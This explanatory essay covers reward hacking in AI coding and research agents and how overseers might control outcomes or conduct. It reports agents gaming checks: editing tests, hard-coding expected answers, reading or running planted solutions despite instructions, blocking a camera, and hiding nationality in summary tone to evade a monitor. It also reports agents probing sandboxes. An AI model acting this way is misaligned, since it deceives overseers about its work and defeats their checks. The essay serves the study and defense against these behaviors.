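The damage from Goodhart's law depends on the errors in the measure. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) writes the measure as M = G + ξ, where G is the true goal and ξ is the error. If G and ξ are independent and normally distributed with the same spread, a conversation that scores two points above average is on average one point better. Raising the score still helps, but only half as much as it appears to. But if huge errors are much more common than hugely good results, the highest scores consist mostly of error, and among them a higher score can mean a worse result. An agent that finds a way to fake a perfect score produces this kind of error.

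### How training can teach an agent to edit the tests

Suppose a customer paid $60 for headphones after a $20 discount, and a bug makes the shop's software refund the full $80. A test that checks for a $60 refund fails. A coding agent can fix the bug, or it can open the test file and change 60 to 80. The test passes either way and the agent gets the same reward, but if the agent changed the test, the shop still refunds the full price of discounted items.

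Now suppose that an honest attempt at this bug succeeds 20% of the time, while editing the test always works. At first the agent edits the test in only 1% of attempts. After each round, the developer keeps the attempts that passed and trains the model to imitate them. An edit is five times as likely to pass as an honest attempt, so the odds of editing rise fivefold every round. If honest attempts succeed 90% of the time, the odds rise by only about 11%:

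| Rounds of training | Attempts that edit the test, hard bug | Attempts that edit the test, easy bug |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 1 | 5% | 1.1% |
| 2 | 20% | 1.2% |
| 3 | 56% | 1.4% |
| 4 | 86% | 1.5% |

The calculation doesn't depend on the model understanding how its reward works. It also suggests that cheating should be most common on hard tasks. Researchers call this behavior reward hacking. *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) defines it as meeting the reward criteria without achieving the intended goal. The term covers agents that exploit a score during use as well as in training.

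### How often do frontier models cheat?

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measured cheating with tasks that no honest agent can pass. Zhong and colleagues took existing coding problems and changed a test so that it contradicted the written description, for example by requiring that 7 not be prime. The agent was told to follow the description and leave the tests alone, so any pass meant that it had cheated.

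GPT-5 passed 76% of these tasks that involved repairing real software projects, but only 2.9% of those that were short programming problems. Some agents edited the tests, while others wrote code that recognized the test's input and returned the expected answer. A few created a kind of number that counted as equal to anything.

Newer models still do this. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) tested four models from 2026 on ImpossibleBench, and the models cheated on 78% to 100% of the impossible tasks. On another benchmark, EvilGenie, the same models cheated at most 2% of the time.

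Roth and colleagues also built their own test from 89 ordinary command-line tasks. They planted a folder called "admin" that held the reference solution and the tests, with a note explaining what the files were for. Software recorded any access to the planted files as it happened, so nobody had to judge afterwards whether the agent had cheated. The researchers varied what they told the agent:

| Model | No warning | General warning not to exploit loopholes | Told not to read the folder |
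|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 0.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 0.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 0.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 16.3% |

The first column probably overstates dishonesty, since these agents had no instruction to avoid the files. In one such run, Claude Opus 5 reported that it had read the tests and offered to redo the work without them. The middle column is closer to ordinary use, where an overseer can ask an agent not to cheat but doesn't know which loopholes exist. The true rates may be higher, because the software could detect only the planted shortcuts.

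Agents cheat more when they control the evidence. Huang and colleagues gave 17 models 38 research tasks, without mentioning cheating. The models hacked the reward in 30.5% of attempts at open-ended research, but in 2.9% of attempts at narrower tasks that required a specific working program. In one open-ended task, every model that ran it graded itself with an evaluation it had built.

Roth and colleagues found more cheating on harder tasks, as the calculation above would suggest, and Gui found the same in an environment where cheating couldn't succeed. Gui gave models 20 difficult tasks from large software projects, blocked the internet and removed every later version of the code. Nearly every model still searched for the answer, first in the project's history and then across the whole disk. Gui thinks they learned the habit in training environments that leaked answers. Some of the searches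 Gui counts, such as listing installed packages, could also be part of honest work.

Cheating can make a measure almost useless. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, METR tried to estimate how long a software task GPT-5.6 Sol could complete. The estimate was either 11.3 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR treated the cheating, and METR considered neither figure reliable.

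*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem by giving agents one set of tests and holding back another. The visible tests check each feature separately, and the hidden ones combine the same features as a real user would. Every frontier agent passed nearly all the visible tests, but pass rates on the hidden ones were lower, especially for smaller models. Ordinary bugs can also cause such a gap, so it doesn't measure how often agents cheat on purpose, but a developer who saw only the visible results would trust the software too much.

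### The case for supervising the process

If agents game results, an overseer could reward good steps instead. Stuhlmüller and Byun made this argument in 2022 for Ought, which was building an AI research assistant. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work before anyone had seen it do so because they understood its parts and deployment plan, and Stuhlmüller and Byun wanted people to be able to trust AI systems for the same kind of reason. An AI business adviser, for example, would learn to recommend decisions that look good to a well-informed supervisor in advance, rather than decisions that happened to make money.

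They gave two main reasons. First, some important tasks, such as forecasting a policy's effects over decades, don't produce results in time to learn from them. Second, as systems become more capable, they may find it easier to tamper with a measurement or corrupt an institution than to do what the measurement is supposed to track, and a system that never trains on outcomes has no incentive to do this.

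Stuhlmüller and Byun doubted that developers would, by default, supervise how systems work rather than train them on results. Developers can almost always improve a given score by training the whole system on it, and in vision and language, systems trained this way had already replaced more structured ones. At least for coding agents, developers have since chosen to train on results, as Stuhlmüller and Byun feared.

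*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) reports early experiments comparing the two kinds of feedback. One model learned to imitate human solutions step by step, and the other trained only on its own attempts that reached the right answer. The models gave wrong final answers about equally often, 22.3% and 23.5% of the time. But when the answer was right, the reasoning still contained a mistake 11.4% of the time for the first model and 19.8% for the second. One solution included the statement "there are 2 days in a day" and still reached the right answer. The reasoning figures are rough because the people checking the steps often disagreed.

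Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, found a clearer advantage on harder problems. They collected 800,000 human judgements of individual steps and used them to train a model that grades solutions. For each problem, the grader chose the best of many attempts. On recent science and mathematics exams, its choice was right 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for a grader trained on final answers. However, the researchers didn't train any model to score well with either grader, so the experiment doesn't show how easily a model could learn to fool the graders.

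Results in mathematics may not carry over to agents, because a wrong step in a proof usually spoils the answer, while manipulating a customer can improve the rating the customer gives. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that when an agent fails because of missing actions or insufficient evidence, there may be no single step that is clearly wrong.

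### How MONA works

Rewarding steps doesn't prevent hacking if the agent also learns from what happens later. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, address this with a method whose full name is Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning favors the action a that maximizes

r(s, a) + expected future rewards,

where s is the current situation and r is the immediate reward. MONA replaces the second term:

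r(s, a) + A(s, a).

A is the overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be, made without seeing the results. The training is "myopic" because later rewards are never credited to earlier actions. The agent can still carry out long plans, but only because the overseer judges that each step will help.

In one experiment, a language model first wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another model graded the tests for correctness, but not for how thoroughly they covered the problem. The test grade counted for a tenth as much as the score for the code. Suppose that thorough tests and trivial tests both get full marks for correctness, but the agent's code passes 60% of the thorough tests and all of the trivial ones:

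| | Thorough tests | Trivial tests |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for writing the tests | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Later reward for the code | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| What ordinary training credits to the tests | 0.7 | 1.1 |
| What MONA credits to the tests | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Ordinary training pushes the agent toward trivial tests. MONA gives it no reason to prefer them, even though the grader can't tell which tests are trivial. In the experiment, the agent with ordinary training wrote trivial tests and scored high on them, but its code did badly on separate, high-quality tests. The agent trained with MONA scored lower on its own tests but better on the separate ones.

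In a second experiment, the agent had to rewrite loan applications without the applicant's nationality, then decide using only the rewritten text. The researchers had built the data so that nationality perfectly predicted the "correct" decision, and a monitor penalized any mention of it. Under ordinary training, the agent learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summary, and the monitor detected almost none of this. The agent described a Welsh applicant's finances favorably, but for an otherwise identical English applicant it stressed how little money was left over. Changing the nationality on an application changed the ordinary agent's decisions but not those of the agent trained with MONA.

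The third experiment used a simple grid on which an agent had to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the game when it detected a box going in. The agent could earn twice the reward by blocking the camera with one box, pushing in the other, and then pushing in the first. It learned this trick when trained to maximize reward over many steps, but not when trained with MONA. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports from the original data that another version of the ordinary agent hacked the reward 91.5% of the time and the MONA agent never did.

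MONA stops working if the overseer bases approval on what actually happens. In another version of the loan experiment, a fixed copy of the model made a decision from each summary, and the researchers used the result to score the summary. The agent again learned to hide nationality in the summary's tone, because the copy responded to that tone.

### Can an agent game approval?

MONA targets only hacks that take several steps. An agent can still earn approval with a single bad action that looks good, such as writing code that contains the expected test answers. Farquhar and colleagues argue that single steps are usually easier to check, provided the overseer keeps them small enough to understand. The agent still has an incentive to persuade the overseer that a step is useful when it isn't.

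Replacing the human overseer with a model adds another weakness. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, warns that if the model rewards steps for looking plausible, an agent may learn to sound correct while becoming less reliable. Heath tested approval from a learned model in the camera game. The best version produced no hacking, but the agent did what the designers intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% when approval was perfect. It mostly failed because it had trained for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, so the result doesn't show whether the hacking would return with more training.

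Approval also limits the agent to plans whose merit the overseer can see. On move 37 of its second game against Lee Sedol in 2016, the Go program AlphaGo made a play that experts first took for a blunder and later considered brilliant. An overseer who approved moves in advance would probably have rejected it. Farquhar and colleagues accept this limitation. The rules of Go define winning exactly, so a baffling move that wins is a good move. But when the reward might be wrong, the overseer can't tell whether a baffling strategy that scores well is brilliant or a hack. Farquhar and colleagues considered MONA unnecessary for the systems of early 2025 and proposed it for much more capable ones.

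Uesato and colleagues suggest rewarding outcomes when a reliable and complete measure of them exists, and rewarding the process otherwise. A shop following this suggestion would reward the process an agent uses to decide whether a customer deserves a refund.

### Can an agent game a bound?

A bound alone gives an agent no score to raise. But an agent usually also has a task or a reward, and if the bound interferes with either, the agent may try to get around it.

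An agent may follow the wording of an instruction but miss its purpose. When Roth and colleagues told GLM-5.2 not to read the contents of the admin folder, it ran the solution program in that folder instead. Its reasoning included the point that the instruction prohibited reading the files but not running them. An enforced limit on refunds has the same gap if the agent can also hand out "goodwill credit".

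An agent can also interfere with the measurement. In the camera game, play ends when the camera sees a box go in, which amounts to a limit of one box. The agent stayed within the measured limit by blocking the camera. It did this not because it was rewarded for being under the limit, but only because blocking the camera kept the game from ending.

Finally, an agent can shift harm into a form that nobody measures. Suppose a shop's agent earns reward for customer ratings and would give away $8,000 a month in unearned refunds if nothing stopped it. The owner caps unearned refunds at $5,000 a month, but the cap doesn't cover discount codes. The agent could give away $5,000 in refunds and another $3,000 in codes. The owner's report would show that the cap held, but the shop would still lose $8,000. If the cap covered codes too, the loss would fall to $5,000.

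Agents under pressure do not always get past their limits, though. Gui's agents had a strong incentive to get out of their sandbox and looked for an internet connection, leftover files and stored passwords, but the sandbox held. The agents in OpenAI's incident had a similar incentive, but their sandbox had an opening they could exploit.

### Measurements that are harder to game

An overseer should read the state of the system directly instead of relying on the agent's account of it. A shop can take its refund total from the payment company's records, which the agent can't edit. Roth and colleagues' file monitoring likewise records access whether or not the agent reports it. For research agents, Huang and colleagues recommend keeping the metrics outside the agent's control and having someone else recompute the results on data chosen to expose likely tricks.

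Zhong and colleagues tested how much it helps to restrict agents' access to tests. When they hid the tests, cheating fell to nearly zero, but agents also solved fewer legitimate tasks. When agents could read the tests but not change them, performance on legitimate tasks recovered. Read-only access worked well for Claude Opus 4.1, which mostly cheated by editing tests, but it didn't stop agents from writing code that recognized a test and returned the expected answer. An overseer can combine the two approaches by showing agents some tests and hiding others, as SpecBench does.

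Gaming also depends on whether developers train the agent on the measurement. Farquhar and colleagues compare training against a weak monitor to using a weak antibiotic, which leaves the resistant bacteria alive. The loan agent learned to express nationality in a form that its monitor couldn't detect. A check that blocks actions during training can have the same effect if the agent loses reward whenever it triggers the check, because it can then keep its reward by avoiding detection instead of avoiding harm. Developers can reduce this risk by keeping some checks out of training.

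Agents also cheat less when they have an acceptable way to give up. When Zhong and colleagues let agents end a task by flagging it for a person, the cheating rate on tasks with contradictory tests fell from 54% to 9% for GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% for OpenAI's o3, although it changed much less for Claude Opus 4.1. Stricter instructions also helped in some cases. On short problems, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under loose instructions and 1% when told to stop and report a flawed test. But MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) includes a case in which a model hacked more often, 95% compared with 80%, when asked to use only the methods the task's designer likely intended. Instructions can make agents less likely to push against a bound, but an overseer can't count on them to replace it.

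## When do regulators and employers control results instead of conduct?

Employers and regulators have long overseen people whose work they can't fully follow. Some watch how people work, and others look mainly at the results. Research on organizations and regulation explains when each approach makes sense, and much of it also applies to AI agents.

### Ouchi's scheme

Ouchi (1979), in *A Conceptual Framework for the Design of Organizational Control Mechanisms*, describes the parts division of a large company. Its purchasing department had 22 employees, who bought about 100,000 different items a year from some 3,000 manufacturers. They asked three or four manufacturers to quote a price and chose among the bids, so they didn't have to study how anyone made the part. The warehouse had about 1,400 employees, and foremen there watched people pick and pack and enforced written rules.

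The staffing figures are weaker evidence than they seem, because moving boxes takes many workers and purchasing had slightly more managers per employee than the warehouse. But the purchasing department would have needed far more people to supervise production at 3,000 manufacturers.

Ouchi argues that an organization can monitor only two things, what people do and what results from it. Its options depend on whether managers understand how the work produces its result and whether they can measure that result:

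| | Managers understand the work | Managers don't understand the work |
|---|---|---|
| They can measure the result | Control conduct or results (Apollo moon program) | Control results (fashion boutique) |
| They can't measure the result well | Control conduct (tin-can plant) | Rely on shared values (research laboratory) |

In a tin-can plant, if every worker and machine follows the right steps, good cans come out even if nobody inspects them. No one can write rules for choosing dresses that will sell, but a boutique's owner can measure each buyer's sales, profit margins and markdowns on leftover stock. A research laboratory can't write rules for making discoveries, and it can't measure results soon enough either, because it may take 50 years for anyone to appreciate a discovery. It therefore hires people whose long training has taught them to value good research.

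Being able to measure a result is not enough reason to wait for it. The Apollo program could have controlled either conduct or results, since engineers could specify every step and anyone could see whether the capsule came back. Hundreds of ground controllers monitored each step because even one failure would have been unacceptable.

Real organizations both watch behavior and measure outputs. *Organizational Control* (Ouchi and Maguire, 1975) studied employees across five levels of hierarchy and found that the two methods are not substitutes.

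### Where AI agents fit

An agent that copies invoice totals into a spreadsheet belongs with the tin-can plant, because its overseer can list the correct steps. As agents become more capable and use methods their overseers don't know, their work moves into the right-hand column. Oversight then depends largely on whether the overseer can measure the results. A company can measure what an agent spends on servers, but it may take years to find out whether the agent's business strategy was sound.

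In Ouchi's scheme, an overseer who can neither follow the work nor measure its result can rely only on shared values. For an agent, the equivalent is training it to have the goals its overseer wants. Ouchi warns that this kind of control is slow to correct errors, so an organization that depends on it can drift far off course. This control also looks riskier for agents than for scientists. Mythos 5 had alignment training, but in the British government's test it still tried to trick strangers into accepting malicious code.

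Ouchi was mainly concerned with getting good work out of people, though, and harm is often easier to measure than quality. A laboratory head may be unable to tell whether a research agent's idea is good, but can still check how much money the agent spent and whether it contacted anyone outside the laboratory. The laboratory can therefore limit harm by checking results, while relying on training for the quality of the research.

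### What happens to work that nobody measures

Even an accurate measure can cause trouble if it covers only part of a job. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) gives the example of paying teachers by their students' test scores. Critics expect teachers to respond by spending more time on the basic skills in the test and less on curiosity, creative thinking and writing. This differs from the usual case of Goodhart's law, in which a measure stops tracking its goal, because the test might still measure basic skills perfectly.

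Suppose a support worker divides the week between closing cases, which the company can count, and finding out what customers need, which it can't measure. If the worker spends c hours on the first and u hours on the second, the company gains c × u dollars, so neither activity is worth anything without the other. The worker is happy to work 40 hours for a fixed salary and to split them as the company likes. Extra hours are increasingly tiring, and after x of them the marginal cost to the worker is x dollars an hour.

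The company now considers a bonus of $10 an hour:

| Pay | Hours closing cases | Hours finding out needs | Company's gain before pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed salary | 20 | 20 | $400 |
| Bonus for closing cases | 50 | 0 | $0 |
| Bonus for both, if the company could measure both | 25 | 25 | $625 |

With a bonus for closing cases, the worker works ten more hours but also earns $10 for every hour moved away from the customers' needs, so the company gets no value from the extra effort. If the company could measure and reward both activities, the same ten hours would raise its gain by $225 and cost the worker 10²/2 = $50.

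Holmstrom and Milgrom prove a more general version for a building contractor whose attention to detail is essential but can't be measured. Among contracts that pay a fixed sum plus a constant rate for measured performance, the best one sets the rate at zero. This holds even if the contractor doesn't mind financial risk.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also show that an employer can encourage an activity by restricting the alternatives to it, and that these restrictions are most useful when performance is hard to assess. For example, a company that can't tell how well its staff serve customers might forbid them to run their own businesses during working hours. Employers can also split up the work, giving one person the easily measured tasks, with strong incentives, and another person the rest. Holmstrom and Milgrom cite research on electronics companies that fits their theory. The companies were more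 likely to employ their own sales staff, instead of using independent representatives, when they found it hard to measure what each person sold.

An AI agent doesn't tire after 40 hours, and its owner can often buy more computing time, so its effort isn't limited in quite the same way as an employee's. But training that rewards closed cases still favors whatever closes them fastest. The same remedies also apply. If a company can't measure how well an agent treats customers, it can avoid training the agent heavily on the number of cases closed, and restrict the tools that would let the agent close cases badly.

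### Rules on means, performance and management

Governments face a similar choice when they regulate companies. Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, divide a company's activity into planning, acting and producing outputs, and a rule can apply at any of these stages. To protect workers from a toxic chemical, for example, a regulator could:

- require a particular ventilation system (a rule on means, which they call technology-based);
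- set a maximum exposure and let the company decide how to meet it (a performance rule);
- require the company to analyze its hazards, plan how to reduce them and keep records (a management rule).

*Performance-Based Regulation* (2003) traces performance rules back at least to Hammurabi's Code, a set of Babylonian laws. Under the code, a builder could be put to death if a house collapsed and killed its owner, but the code didn't specify how thick the walls had to be.

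Rules on means work best when companies are alike and their technology changes slowly, because one method then suits them all. Performance rules require a regulator that can measure results at a reasonable cost. Coglianese and Lazer see the strongest case for management rules where neither condition holds. Ouchi's laboratory has much the same problem, and it chooses staff for their values. A regulator can't do that for a company, so it requires the company to plan.

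Food safety is one example. US inspectors used to check meat by looking at it and smelling it, which doesn't reveal microbes. Laboratory tests can detect them, but perishable food may have to ship before the results arrive. Since the 1990s, regulators have required many food companies to identify where contamination could enter, set a limit at each critical point, monitor whether the limit is met, and correct any breach. For instance, a company might decide how hot chicken must get during cooking and how often to check the temperature.

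This approach uses companies' knowledge of their own equipment, but it also gives them a reason to leave out hazards that are expensive to fix and that an inspector is unlikely to find. The US Food and Drug Administration inspected fish processors only once a year and looked at one product line each time. The line wasn't running in about half of these visits, so the inspector could review only paperwork. Three years after the rules took effect, most processors' plans still didn't comply. The Market Access Rule had a similar weakness at Knight Capital, where the controls on paper didn't stop the firm's orders.

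### Leaky buildings and Volkswagen

Performance rules fail in other ways. In the early 1990s, New Zealand replaced much of its detailed building regulation with a performance-based code. The code required walls to keep out damaging moisture, for example, but let designers and builders choose how. Many of them put plaster-like cladding over untreated timber frames, often without a gap behind it to let water drain and the wood dry.

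A new house of this kind looked sound to an inspector. Over the following years, rain got in through cracks and around windows, and the frames rotted. By the time the problem became widely known in the early 2000s, there were thousands of these homes, and the repairs cost billions of dollars. Some of the companies that built them had closed, which left homeowners and local councils with much of the bill.

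The code wasn't the only cause, since New Zealand had also relaxed its standards for timber treatment and allowed private certifiers to approve buildings. But nobody could observe the result that mattered, a house that stays dry for decades, on the day of approval. If builders put up 3,000 faulty homes a year and the faults take six years to show, 18,000 faulty homes exist before the first clear warning. An agent that writes software with a slow-acting defect creates the same problem and can produce far more in six years than a builder can.

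Volkswagen's regulators could measure the result quickly, but they measured it under conditions the company could recognize. US rules limited how much nitrogen oxide a car could emit, and laboratories tested cars on rollers at a fixed pattern of speeds. Software in Volkswagen's diesel cars checked for signs of a test, such as wheels turning while the steering wheel stayed still. It ran the emissions controls fully during a test and cut them back on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit.

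Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by driving the cars with portable measuring equipment, and the US Environmental Protection Agency publicly accused Volkswagen in September 2015. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software. US law already banned devices that defeat emissions controls, but a ban like this doesn't help much when nobody can see the violation.

Coding agents have similarly written programs that recognized a test's input and returned the expected answer. Measuring cars in ordinary use worked as a remedy, and an overseer can do the same with agents.

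### The case for leashes

Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, argue that governments should regulate AI mainly through management rules. They use "guardrails" to mean fixed rules that ban certain uses, prescribe a design or set a uniform level of performance. AI systems are too varied and change too quickly for such rules. A ban on using race as a variable, for example, wouldn't stop a model from discriminating by zip code, and it could keep developers from checking whether their model discriminates.

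A "leash" is a flexible rule that gives a company's AI system room to explore but requires the company to manage the system's risks and have people oversee it throughout training and use. Coglianese and Crum still accept performance tests for narrow uses. For example, they would expect an AI-assisted braking system to pass the same test as any other braking system.

One of their own examples shows how human oversight can fail. In Arizona in 2018, a self-driving car killed a woman who was crossing the street. Its software had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but couldn't work out what she was or whether their paths would cross. The backup driver, who was supposed to take over, was allegedly watching television on a phone. A management rule would have to require the company to plan for inattention, perhaps with an automatic braking system that doesn't depend on the driver.

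The argument for controlling results instead of conduct is strongest against a single set of fixed limits for all AI systems, and much weaker against limits that a company sets for its own agent. No regulator could choose one refund cap to suit every shop, but a shop's owner can choose a sensible one. A regulator could therefore require the owner to decide how much loss is acceptable, enforce that limit outside the agent and test that it works.

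The EU's AI Act mixes several kinds of rule. It bans some uses and sets requirements for the statistical properties of certain training data. It also requires human oversight in some contexts and monitoring of systems in use.

### Kolt's principal-agent analysis

*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) compares AI agents to human agents such as employees, lawyers and investment advisers. The person who delegates the work, whom economists call the principal, usually knows less than the agent about what the agent is doing, and can't write instructions for every situation. For example, a user might tell an AI agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months, without specifying what it may sell, which customers it may target or how it may advertise.

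The law of agency fills such gaps by requiring a human agent to interpret instructions reasonably and act loyally. Kolt points out that translating a duty of loyalty for AI agents is, in a sense, the alignment problem itself. Principals also rely on incentives, monitoring and penalties, and all three are harder to use with AI agents:

| Method | With a human agent | With an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
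| Incentives | A share of the profits | The agent may not value money, and giving it financial interests could create conflicts with its user |
| Monitoring | Supervision, audits and performance reviews | The agent may act too fast, on too large a scale and in ways that people find hard to interpret |
| Penalties | Dismissal, fines, prison or a damaged reputation | Fines and prison may mean nothing to the agent, and shutting it down may be costly |

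Many failures also come from incompetence, which better incentives wouldn't fix. An agent that misstates a shop's refund policy may just lack the correct information.

Kolt proposes that agents should serve interests beyond their user's, and that outsiders should be able to see more of what agents do. Measures could include identifiers that show when an agent is involved, activity logs and real-time monitoring. Kolt also proposes holding companies and users liable for harm, depending on how well they could have prevented it and whether they have the resources to repair it.

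Under ordinary agency law, a principal is less likely to be liable for an agent that acts independently, so a company could reduce its liability by controlling its AI agent less. Liability for negligence is also usually limited to foreseeable harm, and Kolt questions whether that limit suits agents whose behavior is highly unpredictable.

Whether a harm was foreseeable may depend on how broadly a court describes it. A company that gives an agent hacking tools and internet access can foresee that it might break into another company's network, even if nobody can foresee the exact method. If a court required the exact method to be foreseeable, companies would become less responsible as their agents became more inventive.

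### Where the comparison breaks down

A regulator can't usefully fine an AI agent, but it can fine the company that runs it. The fine deters the company only up to the amount the company can pay. Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of causing $50 million of damage, and a $500,000 safeguard would prevent it. The expected damage is $5 million, so the safeguard is worth buying. But a startup with $1 million in assets can lose only that much, so its expected loss is $100,000 and it saves money by leaving the safeguard out. Compulsory insurance, or limits that apply before any harm occurs, matter more for a company like this.

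Speed is a greater problem. An agent that makes ten tool calls a minute makes about 5.3 million in the year between two inspections of a fish processor. A company can also run thousands of copies of the same agent. Unlike employees, who may make different mistakes, these copies can all make the same mistake on the same day, before anyone has measured the first result.

AI agents are in some ways easier to oversee than people. Kolt points out that they can record their activities in detail, and that researchers can run experiments on them that would be impossible with people. A company can test a copy of an agent on thousands of simulated difficult customers before deploying it, though the agent may behave differently if it recognizes the test.

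An inspector can't keep up with the agent but can test the limits on it. In only a few minutes, the inspector at the shop could submit a refund larger than the purchase price and see whether the gate blocks it.
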